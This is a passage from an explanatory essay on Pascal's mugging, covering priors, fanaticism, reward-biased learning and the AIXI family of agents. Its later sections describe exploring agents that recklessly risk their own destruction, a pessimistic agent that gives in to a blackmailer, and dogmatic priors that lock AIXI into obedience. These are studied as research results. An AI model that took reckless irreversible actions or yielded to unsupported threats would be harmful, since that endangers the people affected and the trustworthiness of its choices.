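so no promise seems worth a wallet. The mugger then calls in his boss and announces that, if he is about to promise x days, 2ˣ colleagues are silently promising the same. Pascal's expected return becomes an infinite sum, and it remains infinite after he divides it by 1,000 quadrillion for the absurdity of the story. He could reply by applying the penalty to the whole package, because 2ˣ promises of x days each make one promise of 2ˣ × x days. That seems a fair answer, though it shows that the penalty has to cover the total stake however the mugger divides it up.

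A prior small enough to offset the mugger's promise can also make strong evidence useless. Yudkowsky imagines the mugger tearing open the sky to show an image of himself at a keyboard. If he promises a googolplex of lives and the agent's prior is one in a googolplex, she would need more than 10¹⁰⁰ bits of evidence to believe him. Her eyes send her brain about a megabit a second, so nothing she could see in a lifetime would convince her.

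The same rule would make her reject good science. In Yudkowsky's example, a colleague finds simple equations that fit every observation of dark energy. They imply that our descendants could support a googolplex of people, so decisions on Earth today affect all those lives. She has to conclude that the equations are false.

Her actions are less absurd than her beliefs. Suppose the mugger has promised 10¹² units, so the penalty reduces her credence to 10⁻²¹. She then sees evidence that is 10¹⁰ times as likely if he is honest as if he is lying. Her credence rises to 10⁻¹¹, her expected return is 10, and she hands over the 5 units. Exaggerating wouldn't help him, since the promised amount, n, cancels out, and she would do the same if he had promised 10¹⁰⁰ units. She pays when the new evidence favours his honesty by more than 5 billion to 1.

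This is an improvement over the other two priors. It also makes her hard to cheat with stage effects. If a liar has one chance in a million of making her see the same thing, by trickery or drugs, then seeing it can't favour honesty by more than a million to one, and she refuses. Yudkowsky was still uneasy that she would hand over the money while almost certain that it would do no good. He thought a person who sees the sky open should suspect the prior was wrong and revise it, instead of mechanically multiplying. He conceded that this is logically incoherent, but excused it because nobody has the computing power to work out a perfect prior in advance.

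The penalty is not a problem when the stakes are limited to what the reachable universe could hold. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* raises the concern that the penalty would make us absurdly pessimistic about affecting the climate, since trillions of future people may depend on it. Yudkowsky's arithmetic suggests that ordinary evidence is enough to overcome the penalty. If the reachable universe could support 10⁸⁰ lives and about 10¹¹ people on Earth will decide whether it does, the prior probability of being one of them is around 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming that prior takes about 226 bits of evidence, and looking around a room on Earth provides more than that.

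A commenter on *Pascal's Muggle* described a case in which Hanson's argument justifies hardly any penalty. A being runs a googolplex of simulated civilizations one after another, and offers selected people in each the chance to spare one person in every later simulation a speck of dust in the eye. Perhaps one person in a billion in such a world can affect an enormous number of others, so being in that position isn't especially rare.

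### Choosing a prior in order to keep one's wallet

Hiller and Hasan's Pascal finally adopts a prior that falls exponentially with the size of the promise. The mugger asks what could justify this prior apart from Pascal's wish to keep his wallet, and Pascal has no answer. If he chooses a credence for its consequences, he is setting his beliefs by their usefulness, much as the utilitarian prior does. The two rules even look like inverses, since one multiplies the weight of a hypothesis by n and the other divides it by n.

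An example separates a legitimate penalty from a self-serving one. Suppose the agent comes to care twice as much about the lives at stake, but the facts stay the same. A penalty proportional to utility would halve her credence that the mugger is honest, although she has learned nothing about him. Hanson's penalty would not change, because it depends on how many people there are and how few of them can be in a special position. His argument is about evidence, so even someone who didn't care about other people could accept it.

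A penalty based on the number of people affected does not cover every case. Bostrom's mugger offers all the happy days to Pascal himself, so there are no n other people who lack Pascal's opportunity. A defender can reasonably extend the argument by counting days instead of people, since a person picked out at a random moment of a life of 10¹⁸ days would be very unlikely to find himself on the day that decides the rest. A penalty on utility itself would cover every case, but it would lack this justification.

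Lowering credence in a claim when the stakes are high protects the agent against a mugger's promises, but it also makes her too confident that the claim is false, which others could exploit. The agent who rejects the dark-energy equations because of what they would make possible should accept bets against them at enormous odds, and the colleague with the telescope data can take her money.

Commenters on the 2010 post tried to state the requirement more neutrally. One proposed an "Anti-Mugging Axiom", which says that the probability of any event times its utility must stay below some limit, given what the agent knows. The proposer let the limit change with her knowledge, because a single limit for every state of knowledge would make some rewards too large for her to believe in, whatever she saw. Others asked what the limit should be. A limit worth twenty happy years would let muggers keep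 taking her money until she could barely feed herself, but with a much lower one she wouldn't save for retirement.

### Refusing without changing one's beliefs

Stochastic dominance offers a way to change the decision rule while keeping the credences and utilities. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of utility, and more likely to reach some level. A lottery ticket that wins £100 on heads dominates one that wins £90 on heads. Paying the mugger doesn't dominate keeping the wallet, because it makes a small loss almost certain.

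In *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), the philosopher Christian Tarsney proposes this rule as a general theory of choice. He thinks a preference for tiny chances of astronomical payoffs is at best optional, so a good theory shouldn't require it. By itself, the rule requires very little, and doesn't even tell someone to accept a coin toss to win 12 or lose 10. But Tarsney argues that people are uncertain about many things their choice doesn't affect, and that this background uncertainty makes many good gambles dominant.

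Suppose the rest of the agent's fortune differs from its expected value by 100 units on average, with larger deviations exponentially less likely in both directions (a Laplace distribution). The coin toss lowers her chance of ending up at least 10 units below expectations from 45.2% to about 45.1%. It also improves her chances at every other level, so it is now dominant and the rule requires her to accept it.

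For the mugger, the background has to be vastly more uncertain. If p is the credence in his promise and b the average deviation, paying 5 units can be dominant only if

$$(1-p)\,e^{5/b}<1$$

At p = 10⁻⁹, paying is compulsory only if the average deviation, b, is more than 5 billion. If b is 100, no promise is large enough to make paying compulsory, because the condition doesn't depend on n, the size of the mugger's promise.

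This elegant defence has two limits. First, the rule permits the agent to refuse but also to pay, because a large enough promise improves her chances of an extremely good outcome. If she breaks ties by expected utility, she will still hand over her wallet. Second, Tarsney's rule protects an impartial altruist much less than someone with modest concerns, because an agent who cares about all the welfare in the universe may well be uncertain about far more than 5 billion units of it. If b is 10 billion, she must pay once the promise exceeds about 7 billion.

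### The case for taking the gamble

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to look for a remedy. Hayden Wilkinson's paper "In Defense of Fanaticism" (2022) defends the view that a gamble with any chance of success above zero, however tiny, is better than a modest certain good if its finite prize is large enough. He argues that denying this view is worse than accepting it, though he does not claim that it is attractive.

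One argument builds up to the gamble in small steps. Imagine a ticket that guarantees one extra year of happy life. You can exchange it for a ticket with a 99% chance of 1,000 years, then for one that multiplies the prize by 1,000 and reduces the chance by another 1%, and so on. Each exchange looks excellent. After about 3,700 of them, you have less than one chance in 10 quadrillion of getting anything, and the prize is a number of years with about 11,000 digits.

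Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show, in "A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values", that any theory has to say one of three unwelcome things about sequences like this:

- A reckless theory accepts every exchange, and so gives up a sure thing for a minuscule chance.
- A timid theory allows someone to refuse an exchange at some point, and so to pass up an arbitrarily large gain because of a tiny extra risk.
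- A non-transitive theory approves of every exchange but denies that the last ticket is better than the first.

Maximizing expected utility makes an agent reckless if her utility is unbounded and timid if it has a ceiling. For example, if she counts each year as 1 unit up to a limit of a million, she accepts two exchanges but refuses a third, which would give her a billion years instead of a million in return for 1% of her chance.

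Timidity looks like the best of the three options for someone worried about exploitation. An agent with non-transitive preferences may pay a little to exchange A for B, B for C and C for A, and end up where she began with less money. A reckless agent will hand over her wallet to anyone who promises a large enough payoff. A timid agent with a bounded utility function turns down some very good gambles, but she satisfies the usual axioms of expected utility, and nobody can drain her money through a cycle of trades.

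Wilkinson also argues against timidity. Suppose the total value of everything that ever happens has a ceiling. An agent's distance from the ceiling then depends on how well people lived in some ancient civilization. She might have to consult archaeologists before deciding whether to take a risk tomorrow, though nothing she does can affect the people they study. She can avoid this strange result by putting the ceiling on the difference her own action makes, but her choices may then depend on how she divides a plan into separate actions.

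Jeffrey Russell's "On Two Arguments for Fanaticism" (2021) weakens the case for fanaticism. Such arguments rely on general principles, for example that parts of the world unaffected by a choice should make no difference to it. Russell shows that these principles, when stated in full, are inconsistent with fanaticism, although restricted versions still support it. He judges all the remaining consistent positions to be very strange.

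A fanatic need not pay the mugger, however, because fanaticism only determines how she should act on a tiny credence she already has. The probabilities in the sequence of tickets could come from a lottery machine she has inspected, but she has only the mugger's word that he will deliver. She could accept every exchange of tickets and still refuse the mugger, if her credence in a stranger's promise falls faster than the promised reward grows.

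LessWrong users were still publishing posts that link to *Pascal's Mugging* in October 2025, including one on bounded utility functions and one on thresholds for paying. People now apply the name to almost any appeal with high stakes, which made Yudkowsky regret coining it. High stakes don't make a probability low, and a one in a hundred chance of disaster is an ordinary reason to buy insurance. Russell distinguishes the mugging from the choice of a donor deciding between mosquito nets, whose benefits are well known, and a speculative project that would help far more people if it worked. The donor may still overestimate a small chance of success, but she can look for evidence about the project, and nobody raises the stakes each time she becomes more doubtful.

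## Learning algorithms that favour rewarding hypotheses

A mugger's victim pays once and finds out too late whether the promise was good. A learner who faces the same choice thousands of times soon finds out if a hypothesis she acts on exaggerates her reward. In that setting, favouring hypotheses by how valuable they would be if true can provably lead to optimal behaviour. Control engineers have known a rule of this kind since 1982, thirty years before the utilitarian prior appeared on LessWrong.

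### How a learner gets stuck

Suppose a gambler plays one of two slot-machine arms in each round. She knows that arm A pays 0.5 on average. Arm B pays either 1 or nothing, and she doesn't know how often it pays 1. She has tried B once and got nothing. Mathematicians call this kind of problem a two-armed bandit.

A maximum-likelihood learner adopts whichever hypothesis makes her observations most probable, then acts as if it were certain. If she tries B once and it fails, that failure is most probable if B never pays, so she plays A from then on and learns nothing more about B. If B in fact pays nine times in ten, she forgoes an average of 0.4 a round for ever.

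Only her underestimates can last, because she would soon discover an overestimate. If B had paid on the first try, she would have concluded that it always pays, played it again and soon seen it fail.

The same thing happens in much more complicated problems. In 1974 Petr Mandl proved that the maximum-likelihood method works if any two hypotheses disagree about the results of every action, since whatever the learner does then helps her to tell them apart. But as Mete, Singh and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning*, bandits don't meet this condition. Borkar and Varaiya showed in 1979 that without it, the learner settles on a hypothesis that is right about the results of the actions she takes but may be wrong about the results of actions she has stopped taking.

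### Raising the reward to a growing power

One remedy is to make the learner occasionally experiment at random. Kumar and Becker (1982), in *A new family of optimal adaptive controllers for Markov chains*, found a way to avoid random experiments in systems where the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and the action taken.

Let J\*(θ) be the highest average reward that anyone could get in the long run if hypothesis θ were true, and let L(θ) be the likelihood of everything the learner has seen by round t. She adopts the hypothesis that maximizes

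$$J^*(\theta)^{\alpha(t)}\times L(\theta)$$

and does whatever would be best if it were true. The exponent α(t) determines how strongly she favours rewarding hypotheses. The utilitarian prior also multiplies by value if true, but its exponent is always 1, and it keeps a weighted mixture of hypotheses instead of choosing one.

In the bandit, let θ be the probability that B gives a reward. The likelihood of one failure on B is 1 − θ, and J\* is the larger of 0.5 and θ. Results from arm A are equally likely whatever θ is, so they make no difference. Among the hypotheses on which A is at least as good, θ = 0 has the highest score, 0.5^α. Among those on which B is at least as good, the learner maximises θ^α × (1 − θ).

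| Exponent α | Best score if A is the better arm | Best score if B is the better arm | Next play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | A |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.148 | A |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.105 | A |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.082 | B |

When the exponent α is 4, she adopts the hypothesis that B pays 80% of the time, although she has only seen it fail. She tries B again if α exceeds about 3.4. If B has failed n times and never paid, α has to exceed about 3.4 × n.

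Kumar and Becker's proof requires α(t) to grow without limit, but more slowly than t. Hung and Hsieh (2022), in *Reward-Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Neural Contextual Bandits*, explain what each condition contributes, and the bandit makes it easy to see. Suppose B in fact never pays:

| Exponent α(t) | Plays of B in 10,000 rounds | Plays of B in 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Always 4 | 2 | 2 |
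| √t | 30 | 294 |
| t/10 | 294 | About 29,400 |

With a fixed exponent of 4, the learner gives up on B after two failures. That is fine here, but an arm that succeeds 90% of the time has a 1% chance of failing on its first two tries, and she would then never go back to it. With an exponent of t/10, she wastes about 3% of her rounds on B forever. With an exponent of √t, she never gives up on B completely, but the share of rounds she spends on it shrinks towards zero.

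### Why the learner ends up doing the best thing

Suppose the learner settles on a hypothesis θ, and let π be the policy, or plan of action, that would be best if θ were true. Let p be the truth, and let J(θ, π) be the average reward from following π if θ is true. Then

$$J^*(p)\;\le\;J^*(\theta)\;=\;J(\theta,\pi)\;=\;J(p,\pi)\;\le\;J^*(p)$$

The chain is easiest to follow from the right. What she gets by following π in the real world, J(p, π), can't exceed the best anyone could get there. J(p, π) equals J(θ, π) because her hypothesis is right about the results of her actions. This equality requires α(t) to grow more slowly than t, since otherwise the bias could outweigh the evidence indefinitely. J(θ, π) equals J\*(θ) because she chose π as the best policy for θ.

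All of this also holds for the plain maximum-likelihood learner, so she never settles on a hypothesis that is too optimistic about what she can achieve, though she may settle on one that is too pessimistic. The reward bias adds the inequality on the left, which rules out the pessimistic hypotheses too. The chain now begins and ends with the same number, so every term in between must equal it. In particular, J(p, π) equals J\*(p), so π is the best policy in the real world.

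Campi and Kumar (1998), in *Adaptive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, explain why a slowly growing bias is strong enough. If the list of hypotheses is finite, a false one can gain only a limited advantage in likelihood over the truth. Suppose B pays with probability 0.9, and the only other hypothesis is that it pays with probability 0.1. After one failure, the evidence favours the false hypothesis by 9 to 1, and this ratio can't change while she plays A. The reward bias favours the truth by a factor of (0.9/0.5)^α, so she returns to B once α passes 3.74. Three failures in a row would raise the ratio to 729 to 1, but an exponent of 11.3 would overcome that.

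This reasoning fails when there are infinitely many hypotheses, because their advantages may have no upper limit. Campi and Kumar found a different proof for a continuous range of linear systems. It uses a bias that grows more slowly than log t, and it covers all true systems except a set of zero volume.

The chain of inequalities does not show that θ is true. The learner may still be wrong about actions she has no reason to take. The proposer of the utilitarian prior would presumably not mind this.

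Like the utilitarian prior, the rule counts the reward twice. That misled the paperclip AI, but here it makes up for the learner's neglect of what experiments could teach her. Someone who treats her current hypothesis as certain sees no point in experiments, and trying B uses up a round in which she could have played A. The bias leads her to try B anyway.

### What the learning costs

A finite loss does not change an average over infinitely many rounds, so a learner could waste her first million rounds, play perfectly afterwards and still count as optimal. Regret, a stricter measure, is the total reward the best policy would be expected to earn in T rounds minus the total the learner can expect.

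Liu, Hsieh and colleagues (2020), in *Exploration Through Reward Biasing*, proved for a wide range of bandits that regret over T rounds grows no faster than log T if the exponent is a large enough multiple of log t. Mete and colleagues proved the same for the more general problem that Kumar and Becker had studied. Such a bound on regret only about doubles when the number of rounds increases from a thousand to a million.

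For rewards that follow a normal distribution, Liu and colleagues' rule is very simple. If an arm has paid m on average over N plays, its score is

$$m+\frac{\alpha(t)}{2N}$$

and the learner plays the arm with the highest score. Suppose α is 4, arm A has averaged 0.5 over 100 plays, and arm B has averaged 0.3 over 4 plays. A scores 0.52 and B scores 0.8, so she plays B. If B still averages 0.3 after 20 plays, its score is down to 0.4 and she goes back to A.

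The logarithm makes these guarantees look stronger than they are in practice. For two arms with rewards between 0 and 1 and averages that differ by 0.1, Liu and colleagues' theorem requires an exponent of at least 640 × log t and then limits regret to about 1,280 × log T. Always playing the worse arm would lose only 0.1 a round on average, so the theorem guarantees nothing better than that until about 153,000 rounds have passed. The learner also needs to know how much the arms differ to choose the exponent, although Liu and colleagues have versions for some kinds of reward that estimate this difference during learning. In their experiments, the algorithms were competitive with the best existing ones.

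*Reward-Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Hung, Hsieh and colleagues, 2020) considers a harder case, in which an adversary who has seen everything so far decides which options to offer in each round. An option's average reward is a fixed linear function of its features, which the learner doesn't know. With an exponent of √t, her regret very probably grows no faster than √T × log T. An opponent who controls the list of options, like the bookmaker who withdrew his wild bet, can therefore do only limited damage to her choices among them. He can still offer only bad options, which the bound doesn't rule out because regret compares her choice only with the best option on offer. Hung and Hsieh extend the method to rewards that a neural network has to approximate, with regret of about √T, ignoring logarithmic factors.

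### Acting on the best hypothesis left

*Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) describes an agent that does not use the exponent. The agent has a finite list of possible deterministic environments. It picks the one in which it could get the most reward, among those consistent with everything it has seen, and follows the best policy for that environment. If a later observation contradicts that environment, the agent removes it from the list and picks again.

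A courier with ten street maps, only one of them correct, could work the same way. She follows the map that shows the quickest route until a street on it turns out not to exist. Then she discards it and follows whichever remaining map shows the quickest route from where she is. If she finds no error in a map as she follows it, she arrives in the time it showed, which is at least as fast as the best route on the correct map, because otherwise she would have picked the correct map. So she does as well as possible even if her map is wrong about streets she never enters.

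Sunehag and Hutter also limit how often the agent can do badly. If γ is the discount factor, ε is a tolerance and |M| is the number of environments, then the agent's prospects are more than ε worse than the best available on at most

$$|M|\times\frac{\log(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))}{\gamma-1}$$

steps. With ten environments, a discount factor of 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.1, this comes to about 6,900.

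Rewards are at most 1 a step, so at this discount factor the whole future is worth at most 100, and everything more than about 690 steps away is worth at most 0.1. A disappointment can therefore make the agent's prospects noticeably worse only during the 690 or so steps before it happens. Each disappointment removes at least one environment from the list, so there can be at most ten. A tolerance of 0.1 out of 100 is strict, and raising it to 10 lowers the limit on bad steps to about 2,300. But the limit is proportional to the length of the list, so a million environments would allow 690 million bad steps at the stricter tolerance.

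When results are partly random, a hypothesis can be false without any single observation contradicting it. The agent therefore drops any environment whose likelihood falls below some fraction of the highest likelihood on the list. Bad luck could make it drop the true environment, but with ten environments and a fraction of one in a thousand, Sunehag and Hutter's theorem guarantees with a probability of at least 0.991 that the agent eventually comes arbitrarily close to optimal.

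### Ceilings and short lists

These results assume that rewards have a ceiling. When arm B could pay at most 1, the gambler with an exponent of √t played this worthless arm 30 times in 10,000 rounds and lost 15 units in missed payments from A. If she also has to consider that B might pay 100 on the rare occasions when it pays at all, she plays it about 7,300 times in the same 10,000 rounds and loses about 3,650 units. If there is no ceiling, she never leaves B, because for any number of failures there is a prize large enough to outweigh them, and the mugger relied on the same lack of a ceiling.

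Sunehag and Hutter's agent also needs a limited list of candidate environments that includes the true one. If the true environment is missing, the agent may rule out every candidate and have no hypothesis left to act on.

A list of hypotheses can also be too long. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example with two actions. The first always pays 0.5. The second either never pays, or pays nothing until some unknown step and 1 on every step from then on. An optimistic agent that considers every possible starting step tries the second action and gets nothing. It then adopts the hypothesis that the payments start on the next step, and tries again. If the second action never pays, the agent goes on like this for ever and misses the 0.5 it could have had on each step. If its list had included only the first hundred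 starting steps, it would have stopped after a hundred failures.

Cohen and colleagues use the example to show that an ordinary expected-utility maximizer behaves differently. She starts with a credence of 0.5 that the action never yields a reward and 0.25 that it does so from the start, and she discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. On a scale where a reward of 1 on every step is worth 1, trying the action once at the start is worth at least 0.5875 and never trying it is worth 0.5, so she tries it. If it fails on step 100, her credence that it never yields a reward rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, less than the 0.5 for not trying, so she gives up. She avoids failing forever, but if the rewards were due to start on step 150, she will never discover them.

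### A fall already taken

The man who thought he might fly by flapping his arms is a problem for the optimistic agent. Suppose each step on the ground is worth 0.5, each step of flying is worth 1, and every step after death is worth 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted total is 100 for flying and 50 for staying on the ground. An optimistic agent in his position would jump unless something it had seen strictly ruled out flight.

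Sunehag and Hutter's theorem still holds for the man who leaps to his death. Under the theorem, from some point onwards the agent does as well as anyone could with the same history. No policy can get a dead man more than 0, so he meets this standard from the moment he lands. If he was already standing at the edge, the leap is a single suboptimal step under the error bound.

Researchers often exclude irreversible mistakes by assumption. Mete and colleagues, for example, assume that the learner can get from any state to any other in a finite expected time, whatever policy she follows. She can therefore recover from any mistake, losing only the time it takes to do so.

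Cohen and colleagues drop this kind of assumption and consider agents whose prospects are certain to approach the best available in every environment that a computer program could simulate. They prove that, for any event, such an agent will eventually either cause it or lose the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or so restricted that it can't destroy itself.

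The proof starts from the fact that the agent has to try everything. Suppose it has tried some plan three times, with poor results, and never tries it again. Some possible environment matches the real one exactly up to that point, but a fourth try there would bring the maximum reward for ever. The agent can't tell the two apart, so in that other environment it would miss that reward for ever, and the guarantee would be false. It therefore has to make a fourth try, and by the same argument a fifth. If each try carries a 1% risk of destruction, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving a hundred tries and about a 0.004% chance of surviving a thousand.

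This is close to Pascal's wager, although the rewards are bounded. The agent has to keep acting on the possibility that the next attempt will lead to heaven, however many attempts have failed. It would also have to keep handing its wallet to a mugger if it kept meeting one. The theorem assumes that no heaven exists, meaning that nothing the agent does can bring it close to the maximum reward forever. But Cohen and colleagues note that the existing agents with this guarantee explore just as recklessly even if a heaven exists.

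One of the three authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, but it bothered him that he might be missing a great deal. He was right not to test it, and an agent that can't leave such questions unanswered is badly designed for a world where some experiments can be fatal. An expected-utility maximizer can decide that an experiment isn't worth the risk, which Cohen and colleagues consider reasonable.

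Their proposed agent, Mentee, leaves the experiments to a mentor. It does what looks best by its current credences, but sometimes lets the mentor choose instead, and does so more often when it expects to learn a lot from watching. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor and almost never defers to it.

Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid containing reward dispensers and inescapable traps. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward on average than the mentor or any of three agents that explored for themselves until they fell into traps. It asked for help on about 7% of its steps. The test was small, and Mentee has no guarantee of safety when it acts on its own judgement, because it could wrongly believe that a dangerous action is safe.

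### Planning for the worst case

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a pessimistic counterpart to the optimistic agent. It takes its hypotheses in descending order of credence until they account for more than some fraction, say 95%, of its total credence. It then finds each policy's worst case across these hypotheses and follows the policy whose worst case is best.

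Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.6 that it can fly and 0.4 that it can't. The optimist jumps. The pessimist has to consider both hypotheses, and since the worst result of jumping is death, it stays on the ground. If the pessimist thinks a bridge has a 3% chance of collapsing, it crosses, because "the bridge will hold" accounts for 97% of its credence. At a setting of 98%, it would refuse to cross, however much it stood to gain.

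An agent like this would rarely try anything new, so it also has a mentor. At each step it draws one hypothesis about the world and one about the mentor at random, according to its credences, and works out how well the mentor would do if both were true. If the result beats the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin, or if that worst case is worth 0, the agent lets the mentor choose the action. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that it defers to the mentor less and less often.

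They also prove a result about safety. For any event in a broad class that the designers choose in advance, a high enough setting makes it as probable as they like that the agent will never cause that event unless the mentor has caused it first. The designers don't have to describe the event, so this covers disasters that nobody has thought of. However, the result applies equally to good events, so it also stops the agent from producing an unprecedented cure. Nobody could run the agent exactly as defined, because the calculations are intractable in general.

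Pessimism protects the agent well against promises, since a large reward on one hypothesis doesn't improve a policy's worst case. It also protects the agent from a threat with a credence of one in a billion, as long as more probable hypotheses already make up the required 95%. But it makes the agent easy to exploit with a threat that is only slightly plausible. Suppose the agent's prospects are worth 0.5, and a blackmailer says he will reduce them to 0.1 unless it gives up 0.3. If its credence in the threat is 0.04, it ignores him. If he raises that credence to 0.06, the agent has to consider the threat. It then compares a worst case of 0.1 for refusing with 0.2 for complying, and complies, even though refusing has an expected value of 0.476 by its own credences.

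The mentor may rescue the agent. If the agent is sure that the mentor would refuse, and its random margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, it will defer to the mentor about one time in seven. If the threat is a bluff, the mentor's refusal will reveal this. But if the mentor would pay too, the agent may keep paying forever, because it will never see what happens when somebody refuses.

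## A prior that threatens endless loss

An agent that always gives in to a blackmailer never finds out whether he was bluffing. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses this fact to prove a theorem about AIXI, the theoretical agent whose formula the proposer of the utilitarian prior borrowed. AIXI starts from the Solomonoff prior over computable environments and updates by conditionalization.

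AIXI takes all its evidence into account, plans for indirect consequences and considers every computable alternative, so it already has most of what the proposer asked of a good utility function. Leike and Hutter proved that a bad prior can still make it follow almost any policy forever, as long as the policy brings in some reward.

### The threat that obedience never tests

Suppose arm A of a slot machine pays 0.5 in every round, while arm B pays a reward of 1 in 90% of rounds and nothing in the rest. The policy is "always play A", and the agent considers two hypotheses about what happens if it deviates. The first is that the arms keep paying as described. The second is that they do so only until the agent first plays B, after which every reward is zero forever.

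Leike and Hutter call a prior that favours such a threat a dogmatic prior, because fear of hell makes the agent conform to an arbitrary doctrine. In their general proof, the policy can be anything that a program could carry out, and the hypothesis without the threat is AIXI's whole ordinary mixture of environments. They choose a small number ε and give the threat a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/2. (Their definition allows weights that add up to less than one.) The proof then has four steps:

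1. While the agent obeys, both hypotheses give every observation the same probability. The likelihood ratio is always 1, so the odds stay at 1 to ε. If ε is 0.01, the threat has a posterior of 1/1.01, or about 0.99, after ten observations or ten billion.
2. Obeying brings the same rewards under both hypotheses, so the agent values it exactly as it would without the threat. Call this value V, on a scale where 1 means the maximum reward on every step.
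3. Disobeying is worth 0 if the threat is real and at most 1 if it isn't. Its expected value is therefore at most ε/(1 + ε), or about 0.0099.
4. This is less than ε, so the agent obeys whenever V is greater than ε.

With the two arms, the agent's calculation looks like this:

| | Threat is real (credence 0.99) | No threat (credence 0.01) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
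| Play B | 0 | 0.9 | 0.009 |

The agent plays A forever and forgoes 0.4 a round. It would switch to B only if its estimate of A's value fell below 0.009, when it would have almost nothing to lose. A single payment from B would then permanently refute the threat, because that payment would have probability zero if the threat were true.

Leike and Hutter note that AIXI's estimate of what its current policy will earn converges to the truth. It can stay wrong only about what other policies would earn, but those errors can be large. In one of their examples, the agent earns 1 for each binary digit it predicts correctly. With a suitable dogmatic prior, AIXI sticks to a policy that gets only every third digit right, while random guessing would get half of them right.

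Good's theorem about free evidence doesn't help, because the only way to test the threat is to disobey, which the agent expects to be ruinous. Giving past evidence more weight doesn't help either, because conditionalization already gives it full weight, and it favours neither hypothesis.

### Bounded rewards and modest horizons

Pascal's wager succeeds at any positive credence because its reward is infinite. Here the most the agent can lose by disobeying is the 0.5 a round it gets from A, so a small credence in the threat would not deter it. If its credence in the threat is t, playing B is worth 0.9 × (1 − t), which is below 0.5 only when t is above 4/9. An agent with bounded utility can therefore dismiss a stranger's threat that deserves a credence of one in a billion. But bounded utility does not protect an agent that starts with a credence of 0.99 in the threat and never lowers it.

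AIXI's list also includes environments that punish obedience, much like the rival gods in the objection to Pascal. They don't cancel the threat, because the agent tests them by obeying. Each time it plays A and isn't punished, it rules out any environment that would certainly have punished it by then.

The punishment doesn't have to last forever. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent would still play A if the threat were only 60 rounds without reward, after which B gave its usual 0.9. Leike and Hutter also prove that if an agent cares about only a fixed number of steps, every policy has a prior under which following it is the only optimal choice.

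They mention two exceptions. AIXI succeeds at predicting sequences if it looks only one step ahead, because lasting punishment can't deter an agent that ignores later steps. A Bayesian agent also eventually acts optimally if it is certain from the start that it can recover from any mistake, its latest observation always contains all the relevant information about its situation, and its horizon keeps growing. No loss is then endless, and the agent has more and more time to benefit from an experiment. So lengthening the horizon from one step to sixty makes the agent easier to threaten, and lengthening it further helps only if the agent has already ruled out permanent traps.

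### Would usefulness choose this prior?

Leike and Hutter chose the policy first and then the weights that would enforce it. Ranking hypotheses by usefulness does not produce a dogmatic prior, so the theorem does not directly refute the utilitarian prior. It does show how much depends on the choice of prior. When two hypotheses disagree only about actions the agent never takes, its credences stay where the prior put them. A rule that breaks ties by usefulness between theories that fit the evidence equally well would decide exactly these cases.

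How the utilitarian prior treats the threat depends on the kind of usefulness it measures. The value if true never favours the threat over the same hypothesis without it, since the best response to the threat is to obey, and obeying earns just as much if there is no threat. With the two arms, the value is 0.5 with the threat and 0.9 without it, so the prior gives the threat a credence of 0.5/1.4, or about 0.36. Playing B is then worth about 0.58, more than the 0.5 from obeying, so the agent disobeys. But 0.36 is a very high credence for a threat with nothing to support it. If B paid only 0.7 on average, the threat would get a credence of about 0.42, playing B would be worth about 0.41, and the agent would obey.

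The value of holding the belief is worse. An agent that believes the threat plays A and earns 0.5 whether or not it is real. An agent that disbelieves it plays B, and earns 0.9 if it is right and nothing if it is wrong. If the agent keeps resetting its credence in proportion to these two values, its next credence in the threat is

$$t'=\frac{0.5}{0.5+0.9\,(1-t)}$$

From any starting point below certainty, this settles at 5/9. Playing B is then worth 0.4, so the agent obeys. Even an agent that started out thinking the threat absurd would persuade itself to obey without seeing any evidence, only because the belief is safe to hold.

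### Choosing another universal machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Theorists express this as a choice of universal machine, meaning one that can run any program. On a machine where a very short code stands for "reward zero for ever after any disobedience", the threat is a short hypothesis, so it gets a high prior. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, note that one can choose the machine so that AIXI's standard prior is itself dogmatic.

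For an agent that only predicts, the choice of universal machine hardly matters. Any universal machine can run another's programs with a translator of fixed length, so the probabilities two machines give to the same data differ by at most a constant factor. *Realism about the external world* (2026) reports that theorists therefore consider the choice largely insignificant, and *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) treats it as an issue only for short sequences of data. Suppose an observer starts with odds of 100 to 1 in favour of a false hypothesis, and each observation is twice as likely under the true one. After seven observations, the odds favour the true hypothesis. AIXI can start with the same odds and never improve on them, because it chooses what it observes. *AIXIjs* (2017) draws this contrast between passive and active learners and demonstrates a dogmatic prior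 that stops a Bayesian agent from exploring.

It is hard to rule out such machines as peculiar, because it is hard to define what makes a machine peculiar. Leike and Hutter consider requiring that the machine and some trusted reference machine each be able to run the other's programs with a short translator. But when ε is 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs only 7 extra bits to run programs written for the ordinary one. The translator in the other direction must describe the policy, but it can also be fairly short if the policy is as simple as "do nothing". The requirement also doesn't specify how to choose the reference machine. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to avoid choosing one by weighting machines according to how easily they simulate one another, but he found that the weights do not converge.

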